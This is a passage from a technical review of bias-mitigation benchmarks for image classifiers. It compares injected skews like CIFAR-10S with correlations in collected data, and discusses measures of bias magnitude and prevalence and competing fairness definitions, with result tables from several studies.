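That method was DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data. The standard deviation across methods was similar on the two datasets, 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. This suggests that the difference in rankings doesn't arise because all methods score about the same on one dataset, which would make their order there mostly chance.

Bell and colleagues then proposed three tests of whether a benchmark is a sound way to compare these methods:

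- Plain training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for a mitigation method to solve.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies, or the benchmark cannot separate good methods from bad ones.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The third test requires a definition of "similar". Researchers often measure a spurious correlation by its mutual information, which is 0.71 bits for color and class in CIFAR-10S. This measure depends only on how often class and group occur together, not on whether a network can detect the group. Bell and colleagues point out that a network given only grayscale pictures cannot use the colors in Colored MNIST, however strongly they predict the digit.

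They therefore measure how much the correlation matters to a particular network. They train the network twice, once in the plain way and once with extra weight on rare combinations of class and group. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log [P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | plain model)]

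K is high when discouraging the shortcut helps the worst-performing group a lot. It is near zero when reweighting makes little difference, which suggests that something other than the shortcut makes the task hard.

Bell and colleagues checked the measure by altering Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the link between birds and backgrounds, and when they added noise to the birds, which made the background more useful by comparison. K fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Mutual information did not change with either kind of noise.

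The table gives K and the results of the three tests for five of their datasets. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly the correlation with other benchmarks' results falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher number is better.

| Dataset | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
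| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Colored MNIST easily passes the first two tests, with the largest spread between groups of any dataset in the study, but it does less well on the third than Waterbirds or CelebA. An artificial dataset can therefore separate methods very clearly and still be a weaker guide to how they will rank elsewhere.

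Bell and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10S. It would probably pass the first test, because plain training is known to do worse on pictures that contradict the skew. It is unclear whether it would pass the third. Researchers could calculate its K, since the group of every picture is known, but the value would apply only to the network used.

One could choose a mitigation method for a new dataset by finding the benchmark with the closest K and taking the method that did best there. In a test on eight datasets, the method chosen this way was the best, or tied for the best, on five. On three of those five, its gain over the method with the highest average across all benchmarks was less than one percentage point.

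The approach did poorly on photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Colored MNIST had the closest K, so the approach selected LISA, the best method on that dataset, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.3% on the photographs. Simple resampling, which had the best average over the benchmarks that Bell and colleagues considered valid, reached 80.0%. This is a single case, but it is the only one in which a digit dataset was used to choose a method for photographs.

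Bell and colleagues also argue that CelebA should not be used as a benchmark, whatever its score on these tests, because its two gender labels are based on annotators' perceptions and could reinforce harmful views of people who do not fit them.

### Chance differences between training runs

The top-ranked method can differ even on a single dataset. On Waterbirds, DFR ranked first in the published results that Bell and colleagues analyzed, but LISA ranked first in their table of benchmark results. Some of this variation comes from the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images.

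Ganesh's results on faces resembled those on his skewed CIFAR-10. He trained 65 models on UTKFace to predict perceived gender, changing the seed, the network and settings such as the learning rate. Overall accuracy varied by 1.12 points, while accuracy on Asian faces, the smallest racial group, varied by 3.24 points. The seed had the largest effect on that group's accuracy.

| Dataset | Range of overall accuracy | Range of minority accuracy |
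|---|---|---|
| Skewed CIFAR-10 | 1.63 points | 11.16 points |
| UTKFace | 1.12 points | 3.24 points |

The minority's results were therefore about seven times as variable as the overall score on CIFAR and only three times as variable on UTKFace, but the general warning applies to both datasets.

For older Asian people, accuracy ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. These percentages fit a test group of 52 people, with 46 correct answers for the worst model and 51 for the best. If the group was that small, the best and worst models differ by only five correct answers, and much of that difference could be due to chance.

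Choosing a model carefully helps only partly. Ganesh kept the models that ranked in the top half on four criteria: accuracy on Asian faces, accuracy on a second face dataset, and resistance to two kinds of disturbance. Ganesh then tested them with slightly different measures. Accuracy for the oldest age group varied less among these models than it had before the selection, but accuracy on a third face dataset did not. A model that looks fair and reliable on the groups and datasets researchers checked may still do badly on others.

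### The data used for tuning

Mitigation methods have settings, such as how strongly to penalize a model for revealing the group. Researchers choose these settings using a validation set, separate from the training and test data, and the skew of that set can determine which model they choose.

Suppose one model correctly classifies 95% of the pictures that match the training skew and 70% of the exceptions, while another correctly classifies 92% of both. On a validation set where 95% of the pictures match the skew, the first model scores 93.8% and the second 92%. On a balanced validation set, the first scores 82.5% and the second still scores 92%. An engineer who used the skewed set would pick the first model, which relies on the shortcut.

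In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) compared seven methods on three datasets, using the same network and the same rule for choosing settings. They tuned the methods on validation sets with different distributions and found that the results depended heavily on which distribution they used. In many applications, developers do not know what data their model will be used on, so they cannot tune for it.

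Many published comparisons assume that group labels are available for choosing a model. Wang and colleagues chose their CelebA models by weighted mAP on the validation set, and Bell and colleagues chose theirs by worst-group accuracy. Both criteria need a group label for every validation image. To give every method its best chance, Reddy and colleagues reported the best test result for each metric over all the settings they tried, so a method's accuracy and fairness score could come from different models. This strengthens their finding that bias still grew, but it makes the scores too optimistic for practical use.

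*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) varies the batch size, learning rate and network for seven mitigation methods on seven tabular datasets. It argues that testing every method under one standard setting, or averaging results over datasets, hides differences in how the methods compare.

### Methods with and without group labels

Group labels for CIFAR-10S require no manual work, but labeling people or backgrounds does, and sometimes nobody knows which attribute to label. *VB-Mitigator* compares five methods that use group labels during training with seven that do not, averaging five runs of each. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of six of these twelve methods. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair. UrbanCars has two misleading attributes, the background and another object in the picture.

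| Method | Uses group labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier per group | Yes | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| Bias Addition | Yes | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
| MAVias | No | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |

Labels helped some methods but did not guarantee success. MAVias, which uses other AI models to describe each picture and find possible biases, did best of all 12 methods on Waterbirds. Using one classifier per group, the best method on CIFAR-10S, came first on UrbanCars, tied for third on CelebA and came eighth on Waterbirds.

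The comparison leaves out plain training, so it shows which methods did better than others but not whether any of them improved on plain training. The low scores for Group DRO may also understate how well that method can work. On Waterbirds, Bell and colleagues reported 84.8% for Group DRO with the same type of network, 18 points higher than in this comparison. They tried 16 combinations of settings, whereas *VB-Mitigator* uses the values recommended in each method's original paper. That may explain part of the gap, though other differences in training could have contributed too.

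### Mitigation methods against well-tuned plain training

Many of the methods Tan and colleagues tested did not reliably beat well-tuned plain training. The way the researchers chose models shows more precisely where the methods fell short.

For plain training, they picked the model whose accuracy on each group came closest to the best they had seen for that group. For every other method, they looked for a model that improved accuracy for both groups over this baseline. If there was none, they accepted one that helped the worse-off group at the expense of the other. They made these choices on validation data and then checked them on the test data.

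| Method | Datasets where both groups improved, out of seven |
|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 |
| FSCL | 4 |
| Resampling | 2 |
| DFR | 2 |
| Group DRO | 1 |
| One classifier per group | 1 |

DFR improved performance for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets. A method can therefore look safe during development and still harm one of the groups later.

RandAugment randomly alters the training pictures and is not a bias mitigation method. Tan and colleagues recommend trying such alterations before specialized methods because they found that the alterations often improved both fairness and accuracy. In their averages, accuracy rose on all seven datasets, but the evidence on fairness is weaker. The accuracy gap between groups widened on five datasets, including CelebA (from 6.76 to 6.80 points) and FairFace (from 0.87 to 1.44). Another of their measures, based on equalized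 odds, improved on four. The gap can widen even when both groups gain accuracy, if the better-off group gains more.

The results on Waterbirds, the only one of the seven datasets without demographic groups, also differ from those on the datasets about people. The table gives accuracy and an equalized-odds score, where 100 means no difference between groups.

| Method | Waterbirds accuracy | Waterbirds equalized odds | CelebA accuracy | CelebA equalized odds |
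|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.6% | 66.5 | 86.6% | 81.9 |
| DFR | 89.8% | 97.8 | 86.6% | 81.8 |
| OxonFair | 90.3% | 95.0 | 86.5% | 78.1 |
| GapReg | 86.5% | 87.5 | 85.6% | 93.9 |

DFR, OxonFair and GapReg all improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize wavy hair, DFR had almost no effect and OxonFair made both measures slightly worse. GapReg, which penalizes differences between groups during training, made predictions much fairer but lowered accuracy by about one point.

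Tan and colleagues conclude that datasets like Waterbirds and Colored MNIST may be too simple for evaluating fairness and may make methods look more effective than they are. The same concern applies to CIFAR-10S, which also involves no trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Results can differ widely between studies even on the same dataset, as they do for the method that uses separate classifiers for each group. On Waterbirds, Tan and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 74.6% for this method, 11 points below plain training. In *VB-Mitigator*, it reached 91.6% on the same dataset, even for the combination of bird and background where it did worst. The two implementations may combine the classifiers differently, and the studies trained their networks differently, so a change of procedure can affect results as much as a change of dataset.

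Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models from 2025 or earlier, which answer questions about pictures and needed no training on these datasets. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL beat plain training on Waterbirds, with 92.4% accuracy and a slightly smaller gap between groups. On CelebA, its gap was also smaller (4.7 points compared with 6.8), but it recognized wavy hair only 68.8% of the time, compared with 86.6% for plain training.

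Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. From the smallest to the largest version of LLaVA-1.6, average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, while the average gap between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap fell from 10.5 points in the smallest model to 3.2 in the largest, though the middle-sized model had the smallest gap, at 2.1. Tan and colleagues found that switching model families made more difference than choosing a larger model.

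CIFAR-10S has no direct equivalent of this test. A model that never trains on the skewed images cannot learn the correlation that the researchers built into them, so any gap between its results on color and gray images must come from something else.

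## How injected bias differs from bias in collected data

Every training picture in CIFAR-10S is either in color or gray, and each property strongly predicts which half of the classes the picture belongs to. In collected data, a misleading property may appear in only a few pictures or may predict the class only weakly. Kuang and colleagues measure how common the property is separately from how well it predicts the class, and argue that benchmarks with injected bias are unrealistic in both respects.

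### Magnitude and prevalence

Bias magnitude describes how strongly one value of an attribute, such as "gray", is tied to the classes. It compares how common each class is overall with how common it is among pictures that have that value:

magnitude(g) = Σ P(Y = c) × ln[P(Y = c) / P(Y = c | G = g)]

The sum runs over all classes, and the result is zero if the value is independent of the class. Bias prevalence is the share of pictures that have at least one value whose magnitude is above a chosen threshold.

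In CIFAR-10S, each class makes up 10% of the training set. Among the color pictures, the share is 19% for a color-majority class and 1% for a gray-majority class, so

magnitude(color) = 5 × 0.1 × ln(0.10 / 0.19) + 5 × 0.1 × ln(0.10 / 0.01) ≈ −0.32 + 1.15 = 0.83

The unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Gray has the same magnitude because the two halves of the classes trade places. Every picture is either color or gray, so the prevalence is 1 for any threshold below 0.83.

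CIFAR-100S with the same skew gives identical figures. Each class makes up 1% of the data overall and 1.9% or 0.1% of the color pictures, so the ratios inside the logarithms don't change.

The magnitude of 0.83 nats is a different measure from the earlier mutual information of 0.71 bits, which equals 0.49 nats. Mutual information weights each class by how often it occurs within a group, while magnitude weights it by how often it occurs overall. Magnitude is therefore more sensitive to classes that are rare in a group, and it becomes infinite if a class never appears there, as happens at a skew of 100%.

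### What the collected datasets look like

With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 1 in existing benchmarks, but only 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS. Their COCO example is the association between men and skateboards. A skateboard strongly predicts the gender label, but few pictures contain one. In COMPAS, the attribute is race and the class is the risk level that a commercial algorithm assigned to a defendant.

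A bias with low prevalence can still be harmful. Black defendants make up roughly half of the COMPAS data, so a prevalence of 0.15 means that their association with risk level fell below the threshold. Yet COMPAS is best known for bias against them. Kuang and colleagues remark that models learn the biases in collected data even though those biases are weak.

The examples also include a collected dataset, CelebA, that resembles the benchmarks. Most of its faces with heavy makeup are women's and most without it are men's, so both gender labels are informative. Researchers often choose this pair of attributes because the correlation is strong, and a different pair could look more like COCO.

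Each prevalence figure also covers only one attribute, while a collected photograph has many. If 20 independent attributes each had a prevalence of 0.08, about 81% of the pictures would carry at least one biased value. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) write in *BAdd* that existing methods do very well on benchmarks with one injected attribute but struggle when several biases occur together naturally. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues point out in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* that mitigation research concentrates on prominent features such as digit colors and animal backgrounds, although real datasets contain many subtler correlations.

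### Why high prevalence needs balanced frequencies

Kuang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence, using a simple case with two classes and two groups. If gray pictures almost always show trucks and color pictures almost always show cats, there must be about as many gray pictures as trucks. If gray pictures were much more common than trucks, many of them would show cats, and gray would no longer be a reliable sign of a truck.

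The formal version measures each group's bias as a fraction of the strongest bias possible for that group. As the fraction required of both groups approaches 1, each group's share of the pictures must approach that of its matching class. Lower requirements leave more room. If the classes are equally common and each group must reach only half of its maximum bias, the proof allows a group to make up anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of the data.

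High prevalence requires frequencies that are fairly even as well as matching. The table shows what their formulas give for a rare group matched with an equally rare class, with the bias held at 90% of the maximum.

| Share of the rare group and its class | Magnitude, rare group | Magnitude, common group | Prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.85 | 0.14 | 100% |
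| 5% | 2.04 | 0.07 | 5% |

When 95% of the pictures belong to one class, knowing that a picture is in the common group does little to help predict its class, so only membership in the rare group is informative.

CIFAR-10S meets both conditions exactly. If we merge its color-majority classes into one class and its gray-majority classes into another, each merged class has half of the pictures, and so does each group. The top row of the table therefore also applies to CIFAR-10S. This balance is useful in an experiment, but few collected datasets have it.

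### Methods that look for the exceptions themselves

Prevalence matters most for mitigation methods that work without group labels. Many of them train an auxiliary model that is meant to learn the shortcut, and treat the pictures it gets wrong as exceptions. Learning from Failure then gives each picture a weight when it trains the main model:

weight = auxiliary model's loss / (auxiliary model's loss + main model's loss)

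Suppose the main model's loss is 0.5 on every picture. An exception on which the auxiliary model's loss is 2.0 gets a weight of 0.8, and a picture that fits the shortcut, with a loss of 0.1, gets about 0.17.

This method works if every picture either fits the shortcut or contradicts it, as in CIFAR-10S. In data with low prevalence, most pictures do neither. The auxiliary model can lower its loss on these neutral pictures only by recognizing the object. Once it does, they receive low weights too, and the main model learns less from them, even though they show objects without a misleading clue.

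To test this, Kuang and colleagues built several versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, each with ten classes and ten colors or kinds of image damage. In the "strong everywhere" version, 98% of the pictures with each kind of damage belong to one class. In "strong in one", only one kind of damage has this pattern. In "weak everywhere", each kind of damage has its own class, but only 50% of the pictures with that damage belong to that class. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set for Corrupted CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. DisEnt is a related method that also recombines class features and bias features from different pictures.

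| Method | Strong everywhere | Strong in one | Weak everywhere | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 35.4% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 39.0% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 52.0% |
| Learning from Failure, repaired | 41.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| DisEnt | 39.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| DisEnt, repaired | 42.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 64.6% |

Both methods beat plain training when the bias was strong everywhere, but fell about eight to eleven points behind it in the two milder versions. Two other methods showed the same reversal, as did all four methods on Colored MNIST. An engineer who chose one of these methods based on the strongly biased data would have got a worse model than plain training gives on the milder versions.

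The results for neutral pictures support the explanation. In the "strong in one" version, plain training classified 65.8% of them correctly and Learning from Failure only 54.6%. Kuang and colleagues also tracked the training weights on Colored MNIST and found that the methods neglected neutral pictures.

*MAVias* (2025) describes the same dependence, noting that methods without bias labels infer them when the bias is extreme and a model can be trained to capture the shortcut.

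However, the label "low prevalence" fits some of these data poorly. In the "weak everywhere" version, every kind of damage has a magnitude of about 0.37, so the prevalence would be 1 at the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold is not obvious here, and their main analysis counts no picture in this version as neutral. The failure on these data therefore shows that the methods have trouble with weak bias, not specifically with rare bias.

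The comparison may also understate how well the older methods can perform. Kuang and colleagues ran these methods with the default settings from the original papers, where their developers had tested them on strongly biased data. Tuning them for mild bias might close some of the gap.

### What the repair achieves

The proposed repair, Debias in Destruction, stops the auxiliary model from learning the objects by cutting its training pictures into patches and shuffling them. This destroys shapes but leaves the image damage visible. The main model still trains on intact pictures. The method needs no group labels, but the engineer has to know which features define the class. For example, when the task was to recognize hair color in CelebA, Kuang and colleagues converted the auxiliary model's pictures to grayscale instead of shuffling patches.

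The repair recovered most of the lost accuracy under the two milder kinds of bias, but average accuracy was still below that of plain training for all four methods on both datasets. The repaired methods did better than plain training on exceptions in one setting, Colored MNIST with a single biased color. They classified between 88.5% and 90.5% of the exceptions correctly, compared with 85.3% for plain training.

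Patch size also mattered a great deal. In the "strong in one" version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure rose from 54.1% to 63.1% with a patch size of 8. With sizes of 2, 4 and 16, it reached only 53.7% to 55.4%. Someone without a balanced test set might not find the patch size that works.

Results on collected data are more mixed. The next table shows worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. In CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and in MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

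| Method | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 45.6% | 50.9% | 76.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 73.1% | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| Just Train Twice, repaired | 81.6% | 65.9% | 75.7% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.5% | 80.2% | 78.7% |

Just Train Twice helped the worst group on two of the three datasets even without the repair, so methods like it do not always fail on collected data. The gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%, or to 86.9% with the repair. Group labels remained valuable on all three datasets, and *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* still calls robustness without them a significant challenge.

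### Can the designer just lower the skew?

An obvious reply to Kuang and colleagues is that a strong skew is a choice. Wang and colleagues had already varied the skew of CIFAR-10S, and the magnitude falls with it. When half of the classes have each majority, the magnitude at skew s is

magnitude = −½ × ln[4s(1 − s)]

At the 80% skew that Jung and colleagues used, this gives 0.22, less than in the "weak everywhere" data. At a 70% skew, it gives 0.09.

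Starting with strong bias also makes sense because small experiments can detect its effects. Injecting bias into every kind of damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10 lowered plain training's score by 32.5 points compared with unbiased data. The two milder versions lowered it by only 2.8 and 3.6 points. Telling mitigation methods apart within a range that small takes many more training runs.

The small losses caused by bias in collected data also limit how much mitigation can help. If unbiased data would improve a model by only three points, a mitigation method can add little and may easily do more harm than good. Strong injected bias is useful for finding out how a method works, but it exaggerates how much the method is likely to help on collected data.

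Lowering the skew also leaves the balance between the groups unchanged. Color and gray always have equal magnitudes, so the prevalence drops from 1 to 0 all at once. With a threshold of 0.1, this happens when the skew falls to about 71%. No level of skew gives CIFAR-10S the prevalence of 0.08 found in COCO.

A different design could combine a high magnitude with a low prevalence. Suppose that only 4,000 of the 50,000 training pictures were gray, 3,800 of them trucks and the other 200 spread over the remaining classes. Gray would have a magnitude of about 2.4 and color only 0.06, for a prevalence of exactly 0.08. But a network might do badly on gray pictures just because it had seen so few in training. To separate that effect from the effect of the link to trucks, the researcher would need a second dataset with equally few gray pictures but no such link.

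Even this version would have a single misleading attribute that the researcher knows about and any network can detect. Color also would not have the social meaning of gender or race, however the numbers are arranged.

### Correlations that CIFAR already contains

CIFAR-10S adds its injected bias to correlations already present in CIFAR-10. *Better May Not Be Fairer* labels the background of each CIFAR test picture with the color that covers most of the area around the object. If two colors cover about the same area, it uses the one that appears farther away. The label counts for CIFAR-10 can be used to calculate the size of a natural bias in the same way as the size of the injected bias between color and gray.

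| Background | Share of pictures | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 28.6% | 0.24 |
| Blue | 24.7% | 0.30 |
| Brown | 21.1% | Just under 0.10 |
| Gray | 10.4% | 0.22 |
| White | 6.8% | 0.28 |
| Black | 4.0% | 0.22 |
| Red or other | 4.4% | Infinite |

The infinite values come from classes with no pictures on a given background color, such as birds on red, and they mean little in such small samples. Except for brown, the other magnitudes are about what an injected skew of 80% to 83% would produce. Overall, background color carries about 0.32 bits of information about the class, a little under half of what the injected pattern carries at a skew of 95%.

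At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 79%, far above the figures for COCO and COMPAS. So bias in collected photographs can be widespread as well as moderate in strength. This is consistent with the mathematical argument, because CIFAR-10's classes are equally common by design, which removes one of the usual obstacles to high prevalence. But the higher figure means that two collected examples are too few to show what natural bias generally looks like.

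It is harder to tell how much networks rely on these backgrounds. *Better May Not Be Fairer* reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 did much worse on some backgrounds than on others within the same class, notably for airplanes, birds and deer. Neither pretraining on ImageNet nor a standard method of altering the training pictures removed the differences. But some of these subgroups are tiny. The test set has only seven airplanes on black backgrounds and eight deer on white ones, so one mistake lowers accuracy on either subgroup by more than 12 points.

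Some backgrounds may also make the object harder to see. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Human Visual Contrast Sensitivity and Machine Vision Robustness*, also labeled the colors of the objects and grouped the test pictures by the contrast between object and background. Accuracy tended to rise with contrast in all six networks tested, more steeply on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A green frog on grass could therefore be hard to recognize even for a network that had learned no association between frogs and grass. Telling the two explanations apart would require pictures of the same frog on different backgrounds.

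Most of the airplanes and ships in the balanced test set of CIFAR-10S still have blue backgrounds. A network could therefore score perfectly on every measure of bias between color and gray and still depend on the sky to recognize an airplane.

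## Fairness questions that color and grayscale cannot pose

When they introduced CIFAR-10S, Wang and colleagues named three differences between color and gender. A picture in the dataset is either color or grayscale, while gender is more fluid. It is also much easier to tell whether a picture is grayscale than to tell a person's gender. And one fixed linear formula turns any color picture gray, while gender shows in far more complex ways.

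CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S also leave three questions open: what researchers should do if the groups have no sharp boundaries, what they should do if they have overlooked the misleading correlation, and what happens when someone uses the model's predictions to make decisions about people.

A redesigned dataset could cover some of this, for example by fading the color halfway to produce pictures that are neither clearly color nor clearly gray. But many disputes about fairness exist only because people have a stake in which group a person belongs to, and nobody has a stake in which group a faded picture belongs to.

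### When a label is more common in one group

On the balanced CIFAR-10S test set, a perfect classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Among people, a label is often more common in one group than in another. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in group A have the label and 300 of the 1,000 in group B do. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it gives the label to 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

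To satisfy parity, the classifier has to make mistakes. If it gives the label to 45% of each group, it must miss at least 150 people in group A who have the label and wrongly give it to at least 150 people in group B who don't. Any shared rate between 30% and 60% leads to at least 300 mistakes in total, but the rate affects how they are split between the groups. At 30%, all 300 can be missed labels in group A, and at 60%, all 300 can be false labels in group B.

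When a classifier is imperfect, equalized odds can also conflict with making its labels equally reliable for both groups. Suppose that, in both groups, a classifier gives a label to 80% of the people it applies to and 20% of those it doesn't. This satisfies equalized odds, but the label is correct for 86% of the people who receive it in group A and only 63% in group B.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces the dispute over COMPAS to this conflict. Critics showed that the system wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups' underlying rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about values,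 and that debating in mathematical terms hid the choice from the people it affected most.

On the CIFAR-10S test set, any model that satisfies full equalized odds also meets the other two standards, because each class is equally common in both groups. A researcher could build a test set with more trucks among the color pictures, and the same arithmetic would apply. But no one would have a reason to want color and gray pictures to be labeled "truck" equally often.

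### Disputed labels, groups and decisions

Every measure of bias on CIFAR-10S depends on the labels being right, which is a reasonable assumption for pictures of trucks. Labels about people often record something other than what the dataset's user cares about. The COMPAS dataset labels someone as reoffending if they are arrested again within two years, so its labels include false arrests and miss crimes that led to no arrest.

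Jacobs and Wallach also discuss a healthcare model that was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs but predicted their future costs instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less, however sick they are. Only 18% of the patients the model selected for extra help were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

A bias score calculated from such labels can look perfect. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients in each group need help, but the cost records identify all 400 in one group and only 300 in the other. A model that reproduces the records exactly has no equalized-odds gap when measured against them, yet it misses a quarter of the patients in the second group who need help. One could imitate this in CIFAR-10S by mislabeling a quarter of the gray trucks in both the training and test sets. Anyone could correct those labels by looking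 at the pictures, but labels based on arrests or medical costs can't be corrected that way.

Group membership in CIFAR-10S is also a fact that a few lines of code can check. Image datasets seldom include how the people in them describe themselves. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that most labels for gender or race record annotators' perceptions, usually with two options for gender and a short list for race. Jacobs and Wallach prefer self-reported labels and warn that inferring these traits from other data is likely to cause harm, even with good intentions.

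People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a model is right for 90% of light-skinned women and dark-skinned men but only 70% of light-skinned men and dark-skinned women. If the four groups are the same size, accuracy is 80% for women, men, light-skinned people and dark-skinned people, so comparing people by gender alone or skin tone alone would show no gap.

Individual fairness, unlike definitions that compare groups, requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so someone must first decide who counts as similar. In CIFAR-10S, the color and gray copies of a picture are an obvious pair, but people disagree about which differences should matter when judging whether two job applicants are similar.

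Finally, CIFAR-10S predictions have no consequences for anyone. Even an accurate measurement of a person can do harm if someone uses it badly. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who correctly measures a client's standing height and sets the countertop to match, although the client uses a wheelchair.

### Gender leaves traces throughout a photograph

Converting every image in CIFAR-10S to grayscale removes all information about the group. Meister and colleagues looked for a similar way to remove group information from collected photographs and concluded that doing so is largely infeasible.

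The researchers also tried to predict the gender label of COCO pictures from other kinds of reduced information, besides hiding the people and averaging the colors. The table gives the AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the classifier receives | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| A list of which of 80 object types are present | 75.4% |
| The person's outline, filled with white on black | 74.8% |
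| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| A list restricted to ten random object types | 58.0% |
| A white rectangle showing the person's position and size | 58.0% |

The rectangle helps because people labeled "female" take up 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for those labeled "male". The traces also appear in OpenImages, another large collection, where average color was about as informative, with an AUC of 59.1%.

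The classifier scored 51.9%, close to chance, when the researchers shrank the COCO pictures to 28 by 28 pixels and removed the color. Meister and colleagues conclude that the shapes in these scenes have little meaning at that size. These changes removed most of what anyone would want a model to recognize, along with the traces of gender.

They also examined an adversarial method that deletes the parts of a picture that reveal gender. On average, it deleted about a fifth of the background, including objects that a model might need to recognize. Of the pixels it deleted, 76.8% were in the background, but this is a weaker sign of damage because the background makes up most of a typical picture, and deleting pixels at random would give a similar or higher share.

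If a classifier can predict gender from a list of objects, it is also unclear what it is predicting. Meister and colleagues suggest that it may be predicting the gender of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella. They caution that these traces of gender are not always harmful and that a model trained for another task may not use them. Because some traces reflect historically important differences between groups, Meister and colleagues want developers to work with the people affected to decide case by case which ones are acceptable.

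### Changing one picture and comparing two groups

Counterfactual fairness compares a model's predictions for the same picture before and after a change of gender, while group fairness compares its results for men and women overall. On CIFAR-10S, a model that passes the first test also passes the second. The two halves of the test set show the same pictures, one half in color and the other in gray, so if no prediction changes between the two copies, the totals for each half must be equal.

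*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* shows that a model classifying photographs of people can be counterfactually fair without satisfying group fairness. This can happen when a third attribute is correlated with the group but not caused by it. The paper's example is hair length. An edit that gives a woman a man's facial features can leave her long hair unchanged. A model that relies on hair length would then give both versions the same answer, but still treat men and women differently because their hair length tends to differ.

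The paper proves a limit on how large the difference between groups can be. For a counterfactually fair model and any classes y and y′,

|P(Ŷ = y′ | G = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | G = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(x | Y = y) × max |P(Ŷ = y′ | x, h) − P(Ŷ = y′ | x, h′)|

Here x stands for the parts of the picture that show the class, and h and h′ are two versions of the parts that show the third attribute. The sum runs over all x, and the maximum is the most that changing the third attribute can alter the prediction. If changing it never alters the prediction, the right side is zero and the model satisfies equalized odds. If changing it alters the prediction a lot, the groups may differ, but the proof doesn't show that they must. The proof also assumes a particular causal structure, which is often impossible to specify in practice, according to the paper.

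CIFAR-10B, the two-class version of CIFAR-10 with random noise as the group, can test this. Its third attribute is a change in contrast. The researchers keep the link between noise and class at 80% and vary the link between noise and contrast from 50% (no link) to 90%.

Suppose a model uses only contrast, which is altered in 80% of the noisy pictures and 20% of the clean ones. Adding or removing noise never changes its output, so it is counterfactually fair with respect to noise. But within each class, it gives one of its two outputs for 80% of the noisy pictures and 20% of the clean ones, so its equalized-odds difference is 60 percentage points.

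The comparison covers plain training and three mitigation methods. Counterfactual pairing penalizes a network for responding differently to the two versions of a picture. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the paper's own method, trains a network to match a plainly trained teacher's average response to both versions. MFD, the older distillation method, makes the groups' features more similar within each class. "Changed predictions" is the share of predictions that change when only the group changes, whether or not they were right.

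| Method | CIFAR-10B: changed predictions | CIFAR-10B: equalized-odds difference | CelebA: changed predictions | CelebA: equalized-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 17.9% | 27.5 points | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.1% | 33.2 points | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
| MFD | 12.2% | 15.4 points | 4.6% | 19.0 points |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 2.9% | 7.3 points | 4.4% | 13.2 points |

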